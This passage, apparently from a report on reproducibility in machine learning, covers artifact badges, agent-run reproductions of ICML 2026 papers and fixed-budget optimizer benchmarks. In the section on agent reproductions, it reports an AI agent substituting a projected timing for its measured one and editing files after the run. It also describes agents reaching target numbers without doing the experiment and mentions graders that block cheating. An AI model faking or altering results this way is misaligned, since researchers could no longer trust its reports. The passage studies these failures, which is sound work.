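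Of the 40 artifacts that ran completely, 14 matched the paper, 12 gave different results, 2 produced no output and 12 could not be checked because the authors had not explained how to compare the output with the paper. Most of the other 86 papers had artifacts that failed to run fully or gave results that nobody could verify, which doesn't show that the papers were wrong. Old software doesn't fully explain the failures, since only 7 of the 22 artifacts from 2024 ran completely.

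The figure is not a failure rate for badges either, because Muttakin and colleagues sampled papers by year, whether or not they had a badge, and did not compare the two groups. They mention an ICSE 2023 artifact with both Available and Reusable badges whose users had reported critical errors, but one example can't show how common such cases are. Neither their study nor Winter's tested whether the comparisons in badged papers were fair, so neither can show whether badges reduce illusory progress.

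### Why the system is hard to extend

Participation is usually voluntary, and at EuroSys an average of about 58% of accepted papers took part. Authors who know their artifact is poor can opt out, so evaluators may never see the papers that most need checking. A missing badge is also hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the authors did not apply.

Evaluation usually comes after acceptance, so a paper whose artifact fails gets no badge but is still published. Some conferences are stricter. D'Elia and colleagues report that conferences on formal verification reject tool papers whose artifacts fail, and that USENIX Security, a leading security conference, requires authors to release their artifacts unless they have a compelling reason not to. D'Elia and colleagues would like evaluation to become mandatory in the long run, but consider it unrealistic to require every paper to be reproducible.

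The late timing also separates the people who judge the paper from those who run the code. Authors choose which claims the evaluators will check, and the evaluators usually run only some of the paper's experiments. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that paper reviewers give the evaluators a written list of the results they expect the artifact to support. A reviewer who suspected a weak baseline could then ask for evidence that it was properly tuned, though the authors would still have to run the extra experiments.

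Artifact evaluation also takes a lot of labour. EuroSys asks each evaluator to take one to three artifacts, and its 2025 committee had 98 members for 45 submissions. If 58% of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS that year had taken part, with three reviews per artifact and two artifacts per evaluator, the conference would have needed about 4,600 evaluators (5,290 × 0.58 × 3 / 2). They would also have needed a lot of computing power. Even at EuroSys, some artifacts that depend on scarce graphics processors can run only on the authors' machines.

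### Verifying what reviewers can check quickly

Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that authors are unlikely to all be required to release code, and propose that conferences strengthen *verifiability* instead. The first level of their proposal is to compare training logs with the paper. At the second level, authors also submit the model's predictions and the short program that computes a score from them. A reviewer runs this program and checks that it gives the score in the paper.

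The second check takes little work because nobody has to train a model again. In a trial, five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes to check a short scoring program and between 45 minutes and an hour to check a longer one. Unlike most artifact evaluation, both checks would happen before acceptance and count towards the decision. The conference would then publish a rating of whether the logs and scores were consistent with the paper. Authors could ask for an exemption if they justified it, for instance because their data were private.

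These checks would catch copying errors, mistakes in the scoring program and numbers with no experiment behind them. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the predictions, and that the logs can't rule out every leak of test data into training. The proposal also doesn't require authors to submit logs from runs they left out of the paper.

### The running examples with perfect artifacts

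The teams in the untuned-baseline and lucky-run cases could both earn every badge except Replicated for an illusory improvement. If they archived everything permanently, documented it well and wrote clean code that others can adapt, they would earn the Available, Functional and Reusable badges. Evaluators who then ran the experiments with the published settings and seeds would get exactly the scores in the papers and award the Reproduced badge. Both teams would also pass the checks that Hicsonmez and colleagues propose, because the scores in the papers follow from the predictions.

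In the lucky-run case, evaluators might have been more likely to notice the problem if the team had forgotten to fix the seed. Evaluators who retrained the model would then get 80.0 on average, and each would have only about a 4% chance of reaching 80.9. Three evaluators who pooled their scores would have good reason to doubt the paper. But evaluators expect small differences between runs, and one who got 80.2 might well consider that close enough. In the untuned-baseline case, retraining without a fixed seed would not expose the problem.

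A Replicated badge would add protection against luck. An independent team that wrote its own code for the lucky-run method would start from fresh random choices, so it would probably score about 80.0 and find no gain. The team would also be unlikely to repeat a programming error that inflated the original score.

The badge would offer less protection in the untuned-baseline case. If the independent team followed the paper, it would try 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, find the same gain of 0.9 points and confirm the result. It would discover the problem only if it also tried 20 settings for the baseline, which the definition of Replicated does not require.

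## What happened when published papers were re-run

Examining a paper's text, checklist answers, code and training logs shows whether its description is complete and consistent. *Checking by execution* means re-running the experiment and comparing the new measurement with the published one. Artifact committees do this for the experiments that authors choose to submit. Other researchers, and recently AI agents, have done it for papers whose authors did not request it.

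Reading a paper and its code can reveal errors that running the code misses, and vice versa. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an ICML 2026 paper in which the learning rate is 0.0001 in the text and 0.001 in the code. A reader can spot this contradiction, but can't tell which value produced the published result or how much the difference matters. Someone who only runs the code may get the published number and never notice the contradiction.

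Released code is also weak evidence that anyone ran it successfully. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an agent can leave the same repository whether it obtained a paper's number or only wrote plausible code. Of the systems surveyed, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds and execution records that would let an outsider tell which happened.

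### Two early counts

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes the largest early test, Edward Raff's attempts to reimplement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017. Raff wrote new code for each paper without using the authors' code, and counted a paper as a success if his code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. By that standard, 162 papers (63.5%) succeeded. This test is harder to pass than re-running released code because the paper has to describe the method well enough for someone to rebuild it. But Raff chose papers that interested him, not a random sample, and a failure may only mean that one person gave up.

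In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 30 highly cited papers, using the original materials where they existed. They dropped eight papers that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. Of the other 22, seven came with code and data, and the team reproduced six of those at least in part. Fifteen came with data alone, and the team reproduced five.

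The gap between six out of seven and five out of fifteen suggests that sharing code helps, but the samples are very small. If code made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Teams that share code may also be more careful in other ways, in which case the code itself would explain only part of the gap.

### From 22 papers to a whole field

Coakley and colleagues applied these two success rates to the 56,800 labelled papers from their test of checklists. By their labels, the share of papers with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From this they estimated, without re-running any of the papers, that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. (The two 64% figures match by coincidence.)

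In essence the estimate is a weighted average:

estimated reproducibility = 6/7 × (share with code and data) + 5/15 × (share with data alone).

For 2024, papers that shared both code and data contribute 64% × 6/7, or about 55 percentage points. If papers that shared neither contribute nothing, the other 9 points imply that about 27% of papers shared only data. The same calculation for 2014 gives 9 points from papers with code and data and 19 from papers with only data.

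The shares are based on 56,800 labels, but the success rates are based on only 22 papers, so the estimated increase is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for six successes in seven attempts runs from 42% to nearly 100%. With everything else unchanged, the estimate rises from 23% to 36% at the bottom of that range and from 30% to 73% at the top. The data therefore support an increase, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to about 43 percentage points, even before counting the uncertainty in the second rate.

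The method also assumes that success rates stayed the same for ten years, which is doubtful. When few teams released code, those that did were probably unusually careful, and less careful teams joined in as release became normal. When Muttakin and colleagues ran 100 software engineering artifacts, only 14 fully reproduced their papers' results. That is far below six in seven, though the field is different and full reproduction is a stricter standard than "at least in part".

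Estimates of the share of papers with public code differ. Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for around half of the 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while another study they cite found it for only 20%. The 64% figure is best read as a rough indication that more papers could be reproduced if somebody tried.

### From coursework to a conference track

The longest-running effort to get people to reproduce machine learning papers began as student coursework. In October 2017 Joelle Pineau and three co-organisers announced the ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge, aimed mainly at graduate classes. Students chose a paper submitted to the conference, repeated some of its experiments and posted a report on the public site where reviewers were discussing the paper. The organisers wanted to know which parts could be reproduced and what resources that took, and said they did not want a simple pass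 or fail.

They also suggested that students who lacked the resources to run a new method might reproduce only its baseline, because researchers sometimes implement baselines badly or tune them less carefully than the new method. This was good advice, since unequal tuning is a common fault and baselines often take few resources to run.

In 2019 the NeurIPS Reproducibility Challenge switched from submitted to accepted papers, so its reports could no longer affect whether a paper was accepted. The challenge stayed small. *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha et al., 2023) presents 45 reports chosen from 74 submissions, in a year when NeurIPS alone accepted 2,673 papers.

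The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge reviewed its record in *Announcing MLRC 2023*. They thought over 90% of papers now came with code, a much higher share than Hicsonmez and colleagues counted, and complained that many participants therefore just ran the code and compared the numbers. The better reports used it to remove parts of a method, search more hyperparameters or try other data. Participants also preferred papers that needed only one ordinary graphics processor, so several groups often reproduced the same one of these papers while nobody tried those that needed more computing power.

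From 2023 the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge published its reports in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with full peer review, and discouraged plain re-runs. By 2025 it was inviting studies of whole sets of related papers, which is close to what a baseline audit does. In May 2026 NeurIPS announced in *MLRC 2026* that the challenge would become an official track that year, the first at a major machine learning conference. A paper qualifies only if TMLR has accepted it as it stands or with minor revisions.

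This gives researchers more reason to look for unfair comparisons, but no more reason to do the dull work of re-running ordinary papers, which AI agents mostly did in 2026.

### What the agents reported in 2026

Some agents mostly read the papers and their code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues audited a random sample of 100 empirical papers from the conference's main track. Their system, AuditOwl, compares each paper's claims with its code and tries to refute its own findings before reporting them. About half of the findings come with a small program that demonstrates the problem.

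AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them, rating 388 as medium or high severity. In just 8% of the sample, it located the code behind every result it traced. Most discrepancies were missing code or mismatches between code and paper, which don't necessarily make a comparison unfair. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. That false-alarm rate is impressively low, but reviewing reported findings can't show how many faults the system missed.

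The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions tried to cover an entire conference by re-running its papers. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, ran the event with AlphaXiv, which makes software for reproducing papers, from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to pick an ICML paper, have a coding agent try to reproduce it and publish a claim-by-claim logbook of the results. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim.

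*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, Hugging Face) reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) counted as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

Also in July, the research-review company SAI, which Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded, used agents to try to reproduce all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks. The agents reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims for 34 papers, and more than 80% for only eight. Chinese news reports disagree about how many papers these counts are out of. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives 92, the number of papers with at least five checkable claims. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026) gives 105, the number of completed reproductions.

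The choice of denominator makes little difference to the headline figure, since eight papers are 8.7% of 92 and 7.6% of 105. How the reports describe the other papers matters more. 程 calls the remaining 58 of the 92 papers impossible to reproduce, but that group includes any paper for which the agents confirmed up to 40% of the claims.

Some of the faults SAI found were clearly in the papers themselves. One paper claimed that its method trains only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but in the released model 6.31% had been trained, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of results from a judge model that was missing from its code.

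Dong and colleagues' audit of 36 papers at STAI-X 2026 produced less dramatic numbers but more repairs. All 20 issues that the organisers sent to authors are now closed. The ICML efforts did not require anyone to ask authors for an explanation before counting a claim as failed, although authors can often explain a failure in a sentence.

### Why an agent's failure is not a paper's failure

At STAI-X, 85 of the agents' checks were unsuccessful, but 68 of those (four fifths) called for no action from the authors. The raw count would therefore have been a misleading measure of bad papers.

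Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on this point because they had people reproduce the results first. They took 36 papers with usable code from ICML 2026's "spotlight" papers, another selection of highly rated work, and listed 1,463 results for the papers' own methods from the main tables. Five people then tried to reproduce each result, working separately on different servers. They used coding agents to help but inspected the agents' work.

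| Outcome of the human attempts | Share of the 1,463 results |
|---|---|
| New measurements compatible with the published one | 70.3% |
| Experiment ran, but the numbers disagreed | 12.5% |
| Missing files, software conflicts or faulty code prevented it | 12.7% |
| Too little computing power, or no access to something necessary | 4.4% |

Wang and colleagues next gave the released code to four AI models and asked them to reproduce the 1,029 results in the first row. People had already reproduced every one of these, so a perfect agent should have managed nearly all of them. Chance would put a few correctly run measurements outside the accepted range. The average success rate was 89.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 67.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who trusted Gemini 3.8 Flash would have wrongly concluded that about a third of these results could not be reproduced.

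When the models instead received repaired code, a working software setup, a script to launch each experiment and a written guide, all four succeeded more than 90% of the time. The published results were the same in both conditions, so an agent's low score can be due to a weak model or poor instructions as well as an error in the paper.

This makes SAI's figures hard to interpret. According to 机器之心, SAI's median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced, far below the 70% of results that people reproduced from a comparable group of papers in Wang and colleagues' study. Part of the gap must arise because that study kept only papers with usable code and affordable experiments, and counted table entries rather than claims. But the agents' limits probably account for much of it.

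Money is the most obvious of those limits. 机器之心 reports that fully reproducing one of the ICML talks would cost a median of about $8,900, and that 17 of them would cost over $100,000 each. The Hugging Face event gave its first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. Many of them could only run a smaller version of the experiment, and a method that helps a large model trained on all the data may not help a small one trained on a tenth of it.

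Some scaled-down attempts barely tested the paper's claims. JIghomena tried to reproduce a paper about running language models on long texts in segments, and recorded the attempt in a logbook headed *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*. The experiment gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, ten mathematics problems, and it solved three. The logbook labelled the result as toy-scale, but no score on that test could have confirmed or refuted the paper.

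Exact reproduction is also impossible when a provider withdraws a model, as had happened to models used in four of the papers in SAI's study. This weakens the papers as evidence, but it isn't a sign that their results were wrong. Hugging Face let participants substitute a similar open model where the model itself was not the paper's contribution, and still counted the attempt as a full reproduction. This is a sensible workaround, though a failure may then be due to the substitute.

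Finally, agents make mistakes. One may compare two runtimes recorded in different units and report a large discrepancy where there is none. In a case that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent added four distances to get a score of 60 when it should have averaged them to get 15, partly because the paper didn't say how to combine them. Independent teams at the Hugging Face event reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so for each of those papers at least one team must have made an error or run a different experiment.

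An agent's success also needs checking, because the target number is in the paper and the agent can reach it without doing the experiment. In one run, an agent that was supposed to time an epoch measured 32.5 seconds, replaced the figure with a projection of 206 seconds and edited the files after the program had finished. Wang and colleagues had a second agent look for such substitutions. In the first round with released code, the second agent rejected 173 of Gemini's 869 matching numbers. On a sample of eight papers that human reviewers also checked, it missed 8 of 39 invalid results.

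Instructions can make the problem worse. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes agents that rebuilt four papers without the authors' code, three times each. A follow-up prompt told them to continue until every recorded target matched. This gave the agents a reason to keep adjusting their experiments until they agreed with the paper, the same habit that produced many illusory results. By contrast, the human reproducers in the *ReproBridge* study had to choose seeds and repetitions before seeing any scores, and could not repeat a valid run to get closer to the published value.

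### New seeds and the same old baseline

The untuned-baseline case and the lucky-run case both pass an exact re-run, whether an evaluator, a student or an agent does it.

New seeds expose the lucky run, provided that the person checking averages several runs and compares the average with the baseline. Suppose five fresh runs average 80.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A 95% confidence interval for the method's true average is

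80.0 ± 2.78 × 0.5 / √5, or about 79.4 to 80.6.

The published 80.9 lies outside it, and the baseline's 80.0 lies inside.

The usual question in a reproduction study is more lenient. Wang and colleagues asked whether the published score could be one more measurement of the same kind as their five, so their interval has to allow for the luck of a single run:

80.0 ± 2.78 × 0.5 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 78.5 to 81.5.

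By this test, 80.9 is a compatible score, so the lucky run counts as reproduced. The score also counts as reproduced if the paper openly reports the best of 20 runs. Under their rules, the best-of-20 score is then the quantity to reproduce, so each person would train 20 models, keep the best and get about 80.9 again. Both rules are reasonable for finding out whether authors could have obtained their numbers honestly, but neither tests whether the new method is better than the old one.

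| Check | Untuned-baseline case | Lucky-run case |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, settings and seed | 80.9, gain confirmed | 80.9, gain confirmed |
| Five new seeds, with room for single-run luck | 80.9, gain confirmed | 80.9 accepted as compatible |
| Average of five new seeds against the baseline | 80.9 against 80.0, gain confirmed | 80.0 against 80.0, gain gone |
| Baseline tuned with 20 settings | 80.9 against 80.9, gain gone | Not the fault in this case |

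Re-running a paper with new seeds doesn't reveal that its baseline was untuned. Wang and colleagues would not have re-run the baseline, because they listed only results of each paper's own method. A student who followed the 2017 advice and worked only on the baseline would have a much better chance of finding the problem, since tuning the baseline properly could show that the gain was illusory without running the new method.

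## Benchmarks that fix the budget

A fixed-budget benchmark holds every entrant to the same limit, whereas retuning a published paper's baseline is optional extra work. The strength of the comparison depends on which resource the organisers limit, because entrants can use as much as they like of everything else.

### What a budget can cover

| Budget | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
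|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning trials | AlgoPerf, for training algorithms | 20 hyperparameter settings for each task | The range that the settings come from |
| Training computation | DataComp, for image-and-text datasets | The model, the training code and the number of examples the model sees | The choice of training data |
| Wall-clock time | MLPerf Training, for computer systems | The score to reach, with time as the measure | The hardware |
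| Data | BabyLM, for language models | 100 million words of text, or 10 million | The design of the model and its tuning |
| Interactions | Atari 100k, for game-playing agents | 100,000 actions in each game, about two hours of play | Computation, model size and tuning |

MLPerf fixes the result and measures how long training takes to reach it, rather than fixing the budget. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, explain that entrants in its Closed Division must train a mathematical equivalent of a reference model but can use any hardware, so a fast time is evidence of fast hardware. The Open Division also lets entrants change the model and the algorithm, which makes it impossible to tell whether a fast time comes from those changes or from more powerful hardware.

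Of these five, only AlgoPerf limits tuning (DomainBed does too, with 20 random trials per method). Atari 100k allows 100,000 actions per game in each training run, but a team can tune its own agent over a thousand runs and then copy the baseline's score from an older paper. The rule therefore doesn't prevent comparisons with an untuned baseline. It also doesn't rule out gains due to luck, as a statistical re-analysis of the benchmark's published scores later showed.

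### The expected best of n trials

Readers can't tell from a score at one tuning budget what the score would be at another. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to estimate this from runs a team has already done. Suppose the team tried B random settings and sorted the validation scores from lowest, v_1, to highest, v_B. The method estimates the best score the team would have had, on average, after only n trials.

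Let F(v_i) be the share of scores no higher than v_i, which is i/B if all the scores differ. The best of n random draws is no higher than v_i only if every one of the n draws is, and the probability of that is F(v_i)^n. Subtracting the same probability for the next score down leaves the probability that the best draw is exactly v_i. Weighting each score by its probability gives

expected best of n trials = Σ v_i × (F(v_i)^n − F(v_(i−1))^n),

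where the sum runs over all B scores and F(v_0) is zero. Unlike the formula behind the two running examples, this one doesn't assume a bell curve.

For the scores 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, the expected best from one trial is their average, 80.0, because each is equally likely. With two trials, the probabilities of each score being the best are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best is 80.8. With five trials, it is about 81.6. It is below 82 because the formula allows the same score to be drawn more than once, so five draws miss the top score about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

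Tang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the estimate is therefore too low on average. They proposed drawing without repetition, which gives 81.0 for two trials and 82 for five. This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues compared the two versions in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), using 100 tuning runs for each of two text classifiers, one better than the other. They repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 runs per classifier and estimated the best score for that many trials. The unbiased version picked the worse classifier more often. When the number of trials equals the number of runs, as it did here, that version returns the highest score observed. Most papers report that score, so the result also counts against the usual practice.

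Rankings can reverse as n grows. Suppose a second method's five settings score 80.6, 80.8, 81.0, 81.2 and 81.4. A poor choice of setting hurts this method less than the first, but its best score is lower.

| Trials | First method (78 to 82) | Second method (80.6 to 81.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| 5 | 81.6 | 81.3 |

The second method wins by one point with one trial but loses by 0.3 points with five. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and both would be right for the budget they used.

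### AlgoPerf and its two tuning rules

Optimizers are the best-studied case. An optimizer is the rule for updating a model's weights based on its errors on each batch of examples. AdamW has been the default for years, although researchers have proposed well over a hundred alternatives, nearly all with hyperparameters to tune.

In 2021, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig tried to compare optimizers evenly by running 15 popular ones at four tuning budgets. They found that the best choice varied from problem to problem and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. But most of their problems were small, as Dahl and colleagues point out. They also chose the search ranges themselves, so an advocate of a losing optimizer could object that they had tuned it badly.

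AlgoPerf, which Dahl and colleagues designed for the industry consortium MLCommons, makes the advocates responsible for tuning. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organisers time how long it takes to reach a set score on each of eight tasks, from translation to reconstructing MRI scans, all on identical hardware. Entrants can't touch the models or the data pipeline. They compete under one of two rules:

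- Under *external tuning*, entrants supply one search range for all the tasks, or a list of 20 settings. The organisers try 20 settings on each task, pick the one that reaches the validation target fastest, and record its time to the test target. They repeat this search five times and take the median.
- Under *self-tuning*, the algorithm gets a single run with no outside help, so any time it spends adjusting itself counts. At the first competition these entries had three times the runtime limit, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025).

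An experiment by Dahl and colleagues shows why all competitors must pursue the same goal. They trained an image classifier with AdamW for 233,333 steps and again for 186,666. The median error was 22.6% with the longer schedule and 22.7% with the shorter one, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. The shorter schedule made AdamW look 20% faster, although the algorithm hadn't changed. A team that times its own method against a published run can get the same misleading speedup, because whoever published that run was probably aiming for a low error rather than a short training time.

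The first competition, in 2024, drew 18 submissions from ten teams. MLCommons reports that the winner under external tuning, Distributed Shampoo, trained models 28% faster than the baseline, a well-tuned AdamW variant called NAdamW. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by 8%. These gains are smaller than the 2× speedups often claimed in the field, but they are more credible because the organisers ran every entry themselves.

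A second self-tuning round followed in 2026, with nine tasks and 13 submissions. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, though it reached the target on only six tasks. An entry named AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past updates to AdamW, came second. Its submitters had set that average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the average did almost nothing and the entry was effectively plain AdamW. A version of AdEMAMix that did use the slow average came twelfth. A fair comparison can establish that an entry is fast, but finding out why still requires reading the code.

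Kasimbeg and colleagues also found a real case of the reversal in the table above. They tried 100 settings for each of several optimizers and calculated the expected best result for different numbers of trials. DiLoCo, which wraps a second optimizer around AdamW, had the best expected result with up to five trials. Only 1% of its settings did very badly, compared with about 70% each for NAdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon did better than DiLoCo.

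### Re-tests of language-model optimizers

Training a large language model is so expensive that even a small speedup would be valuable, and many papers have claimed large speedups. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists claims of 1.4 to 3 times AdamW's speed, most commonly 2 times, and tests eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

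They traced much of the discrepancy to one hyperparameter, the learning rate. Several of the papers had run AdamW with settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have been reported as twice as fast as that baseline, a large-scale instance of the untuned-baseline case.

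Wen and colleagues measured each optimizer's speedup over AdamW as a ratio of training text. They fitted a curve to AdamW's loss (its prediction error) at different amounts of text, used the curve to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss, and divided that estimate by the amount the other optimizer had used.

| Optimizer | Claimed | Measured at 130M | Measured at 300M–520M | Measured at 1.2B |
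|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| SOAP | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average | Under 1.2× on average | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant gain | No significant gain | Not tested |

AdamW was tuned separately in the SOAP paper, whose claimed speedup came closest to the measured one. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining gain no longer improved scores on tests of reading and reasoning. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar figure for Muon, which needed 10–15% less text than AdamW to reach the same loss, a speedup of about 1.1 to 1.2×.

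In this re-test, the team changed one hyperparameter at a time and stopped when no change helped noticeably. The number of trials was not fixed, so optimizers with more hyperparameters could get more runs. This is a good way to find out what each method can do at its best. AlgoPerf addresses the more practical question of what a method can do for someone who can run only 20 trials.

Careful tuning did not settle the ranking, though. Semenov and colleagues (2025) also tuned extensively and varied model size and training length in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, but found that AdEMAMix and MARS beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while Wen's used at least 400,000.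 Small batches give noisy updates, which favours optimizers that average over many of them. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rates more thoroughly. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the dispute and they call it an initial investigation.

The outcome of a comparison can also depend on whether the budget fixes data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tested the optimizers Muon and AdamW with 23 settings each on two small language models and two small image classifiers. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW was 3–7% better on language. Muon needs extra matrix calculations at every step, and in this implementation the optimizer took up more than half of the training time. Larger models and better code reduce that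 share, so the result is weak evidence of how the two compare in a big laboratory. But the claim that Muon is more efficient is incomplete unless it specifies data or time.

### The nanoGPT speed record

The public nanoGPT speed record shows that a race to a fixed target can produce more than tricks for winning that race. The task is to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard set of web text, as fast as possible, on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) report in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that the time fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under three in May 2025, over 21 successive records. They name the Muon optimizer as the most notable invention to come out of the race.

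Muon evens out the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. It has since spread well beyond the competition. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4.

The format probably helped, because each record comes with its training script and the next entrant starts from that script. If the current record has a badly chosen learning rate, anyone can take the record by fixing it, so weak baselines don't last long. Muon had to beat a program that other people were trying to speed up, which is a harder test than beating a baseline that Muon's inventors had set up themselves.

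The later claim of a 2× speedup was still too high, at least for the models that Wen and colleagues tested. They also fitted a trend to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but several laboratories have since chosen Muon for much larger models. Their choice isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, because these laboratories lose money if they pick a worse optimizer.

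Kasimbeg and colleagues make two fair criticisms of the speed record. Entrants can change the model and the optimizer at once, so a faster time doesn't show which change was responsible, and the runs are too short to show how an optimizer performs over long training. The case for Muon is convincing because other teams later tested it separately, on longer runs and other models.

### Objections and replies

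A comparison that gives each method the same number of tuning trials can still be unfair if the search ranges differ. Dahl and colleagues gave AdamW 20 trials from a narrow range of settings and 20 from a broad range that contained the narrow one. The narrow range did better on all eight tasks. On one image classifier, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. Both ranges looked reasonable beforehand, so a researcher could unknowingly weaken a baseline by giving it the broad one. The choice of which hyperparameters to tune also matters. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, NAdamW scored 0.85 and AdamW 0.60 when both searches included a hyperparameter called β1, but both scored 0.60 when β1 stayed at its default value.

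The designers reply that an optimizer without a tuning procedure isn't a complete method. They consider the search range part of the entry, and think a method that is hard to tune deserves a lower score because its users will also struggle to tune it. This is a good answer for a competition, where people who want a method to win choose its range. It is much weaker for an ordinary paper, where the inventors of the new method also choose the baseline's range. Giving both methods 20 trials doesn't then ensure a fair comparison, because the baseline's range may be poorly chosen.

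Small budgets may also reward methods that fail at scale. *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (2018) tested how well short training runs predict longer ones. The rankings of settings correlated well (about 0.87) when training became three times as long, but there was almost no correlation between runs of 400 seconds and runs of three hours. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer with up to four times the standard amount of text for a model's size, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times.

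Nobody has a solution to this that takes little compute. Wen and colleagues recommend testing at several sizes and training lengths and comparing only finished runs, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross late in training. Dahl and colleagues agree that measuring at much larger and smaller scales would be ideal, but their benchmark already takes a lot of compute. One run through the eight tasks can take about 100 hours, and external tuning requires 100 runs of each task, so evaluating one entry could take an eight-processor machine up to 10,000 hours, or more than a year.

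Entrants may also specialise in the benchmark itself. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the nanoGPT record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level GPU code, an improvement that may not help anyone training a different model. Prime Intellect set coding agents to work on a nanoGPT optimizer benchmark and required new ideas instead of recombinations of known ones, but the agents produced none. Entrants can also cheat. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the same task to train AI agents, and its grader fails any script that alters the validation text or how often the program reports its loss.

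To limit specialisation, AlgoPerf requires entrants to use the same algorithm and search range on every task, and a jury can disqualify code that recognises a particular task and looks up the best settings for it. The organisers also use variants of the tasks, which they pick at random once entries are final. Dahl and colleagues admit that good variants were hard to devise and that 20 trials may still allow too much tailoring, since a list of 20 settings for eight tasks can include two made for each, with four left over. Self-tuning prevents this because a single configuration has to work on every task.

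### The running examples on equal budgets

Even small equal budgets are enough to detect the untuned-baseline case. The two methods respond to tuning in the same way, so they tie on average at any equal number of settings. But the baseline's search range still has to be sensible. If it were so wide that only five of the 20 settings were any good, the baseline would reach about 80.6 instead of 80.9, and the comparison would still show a false gain of 0.3 points despite the equal budgets.

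The lucky-run case is harder to fix this way. Suppose the team also runs the baseline with 20 seeds and reports its best score. Both methods' best scores would then average about 80.9, so neither method would have an advantage, but both scores would be too high. One of these equally good methods would still typically beat the other by about 0.3 points by chance, because the gap between two best-of-20 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.37 points.

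The team can avoid this by reporting the average of its repeated runs. Fresh test data can also help if the best run happened to suit the particular test examples, because its score will fall on new ones. But if the seed happened to produce a better model, the score will stay high, and only more training runs will show that the method usually does worse.

AlgoPerf's external rule uses both remedies. It picks the setting with the fastest validation time, scores that setting by its test time, and repeats the whole search five times. Each search still keeps the fastest of 20 trials, so every entry's time reflects some luck, but all entries get the same number of trials.

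## Standard rules for choosing which model to report

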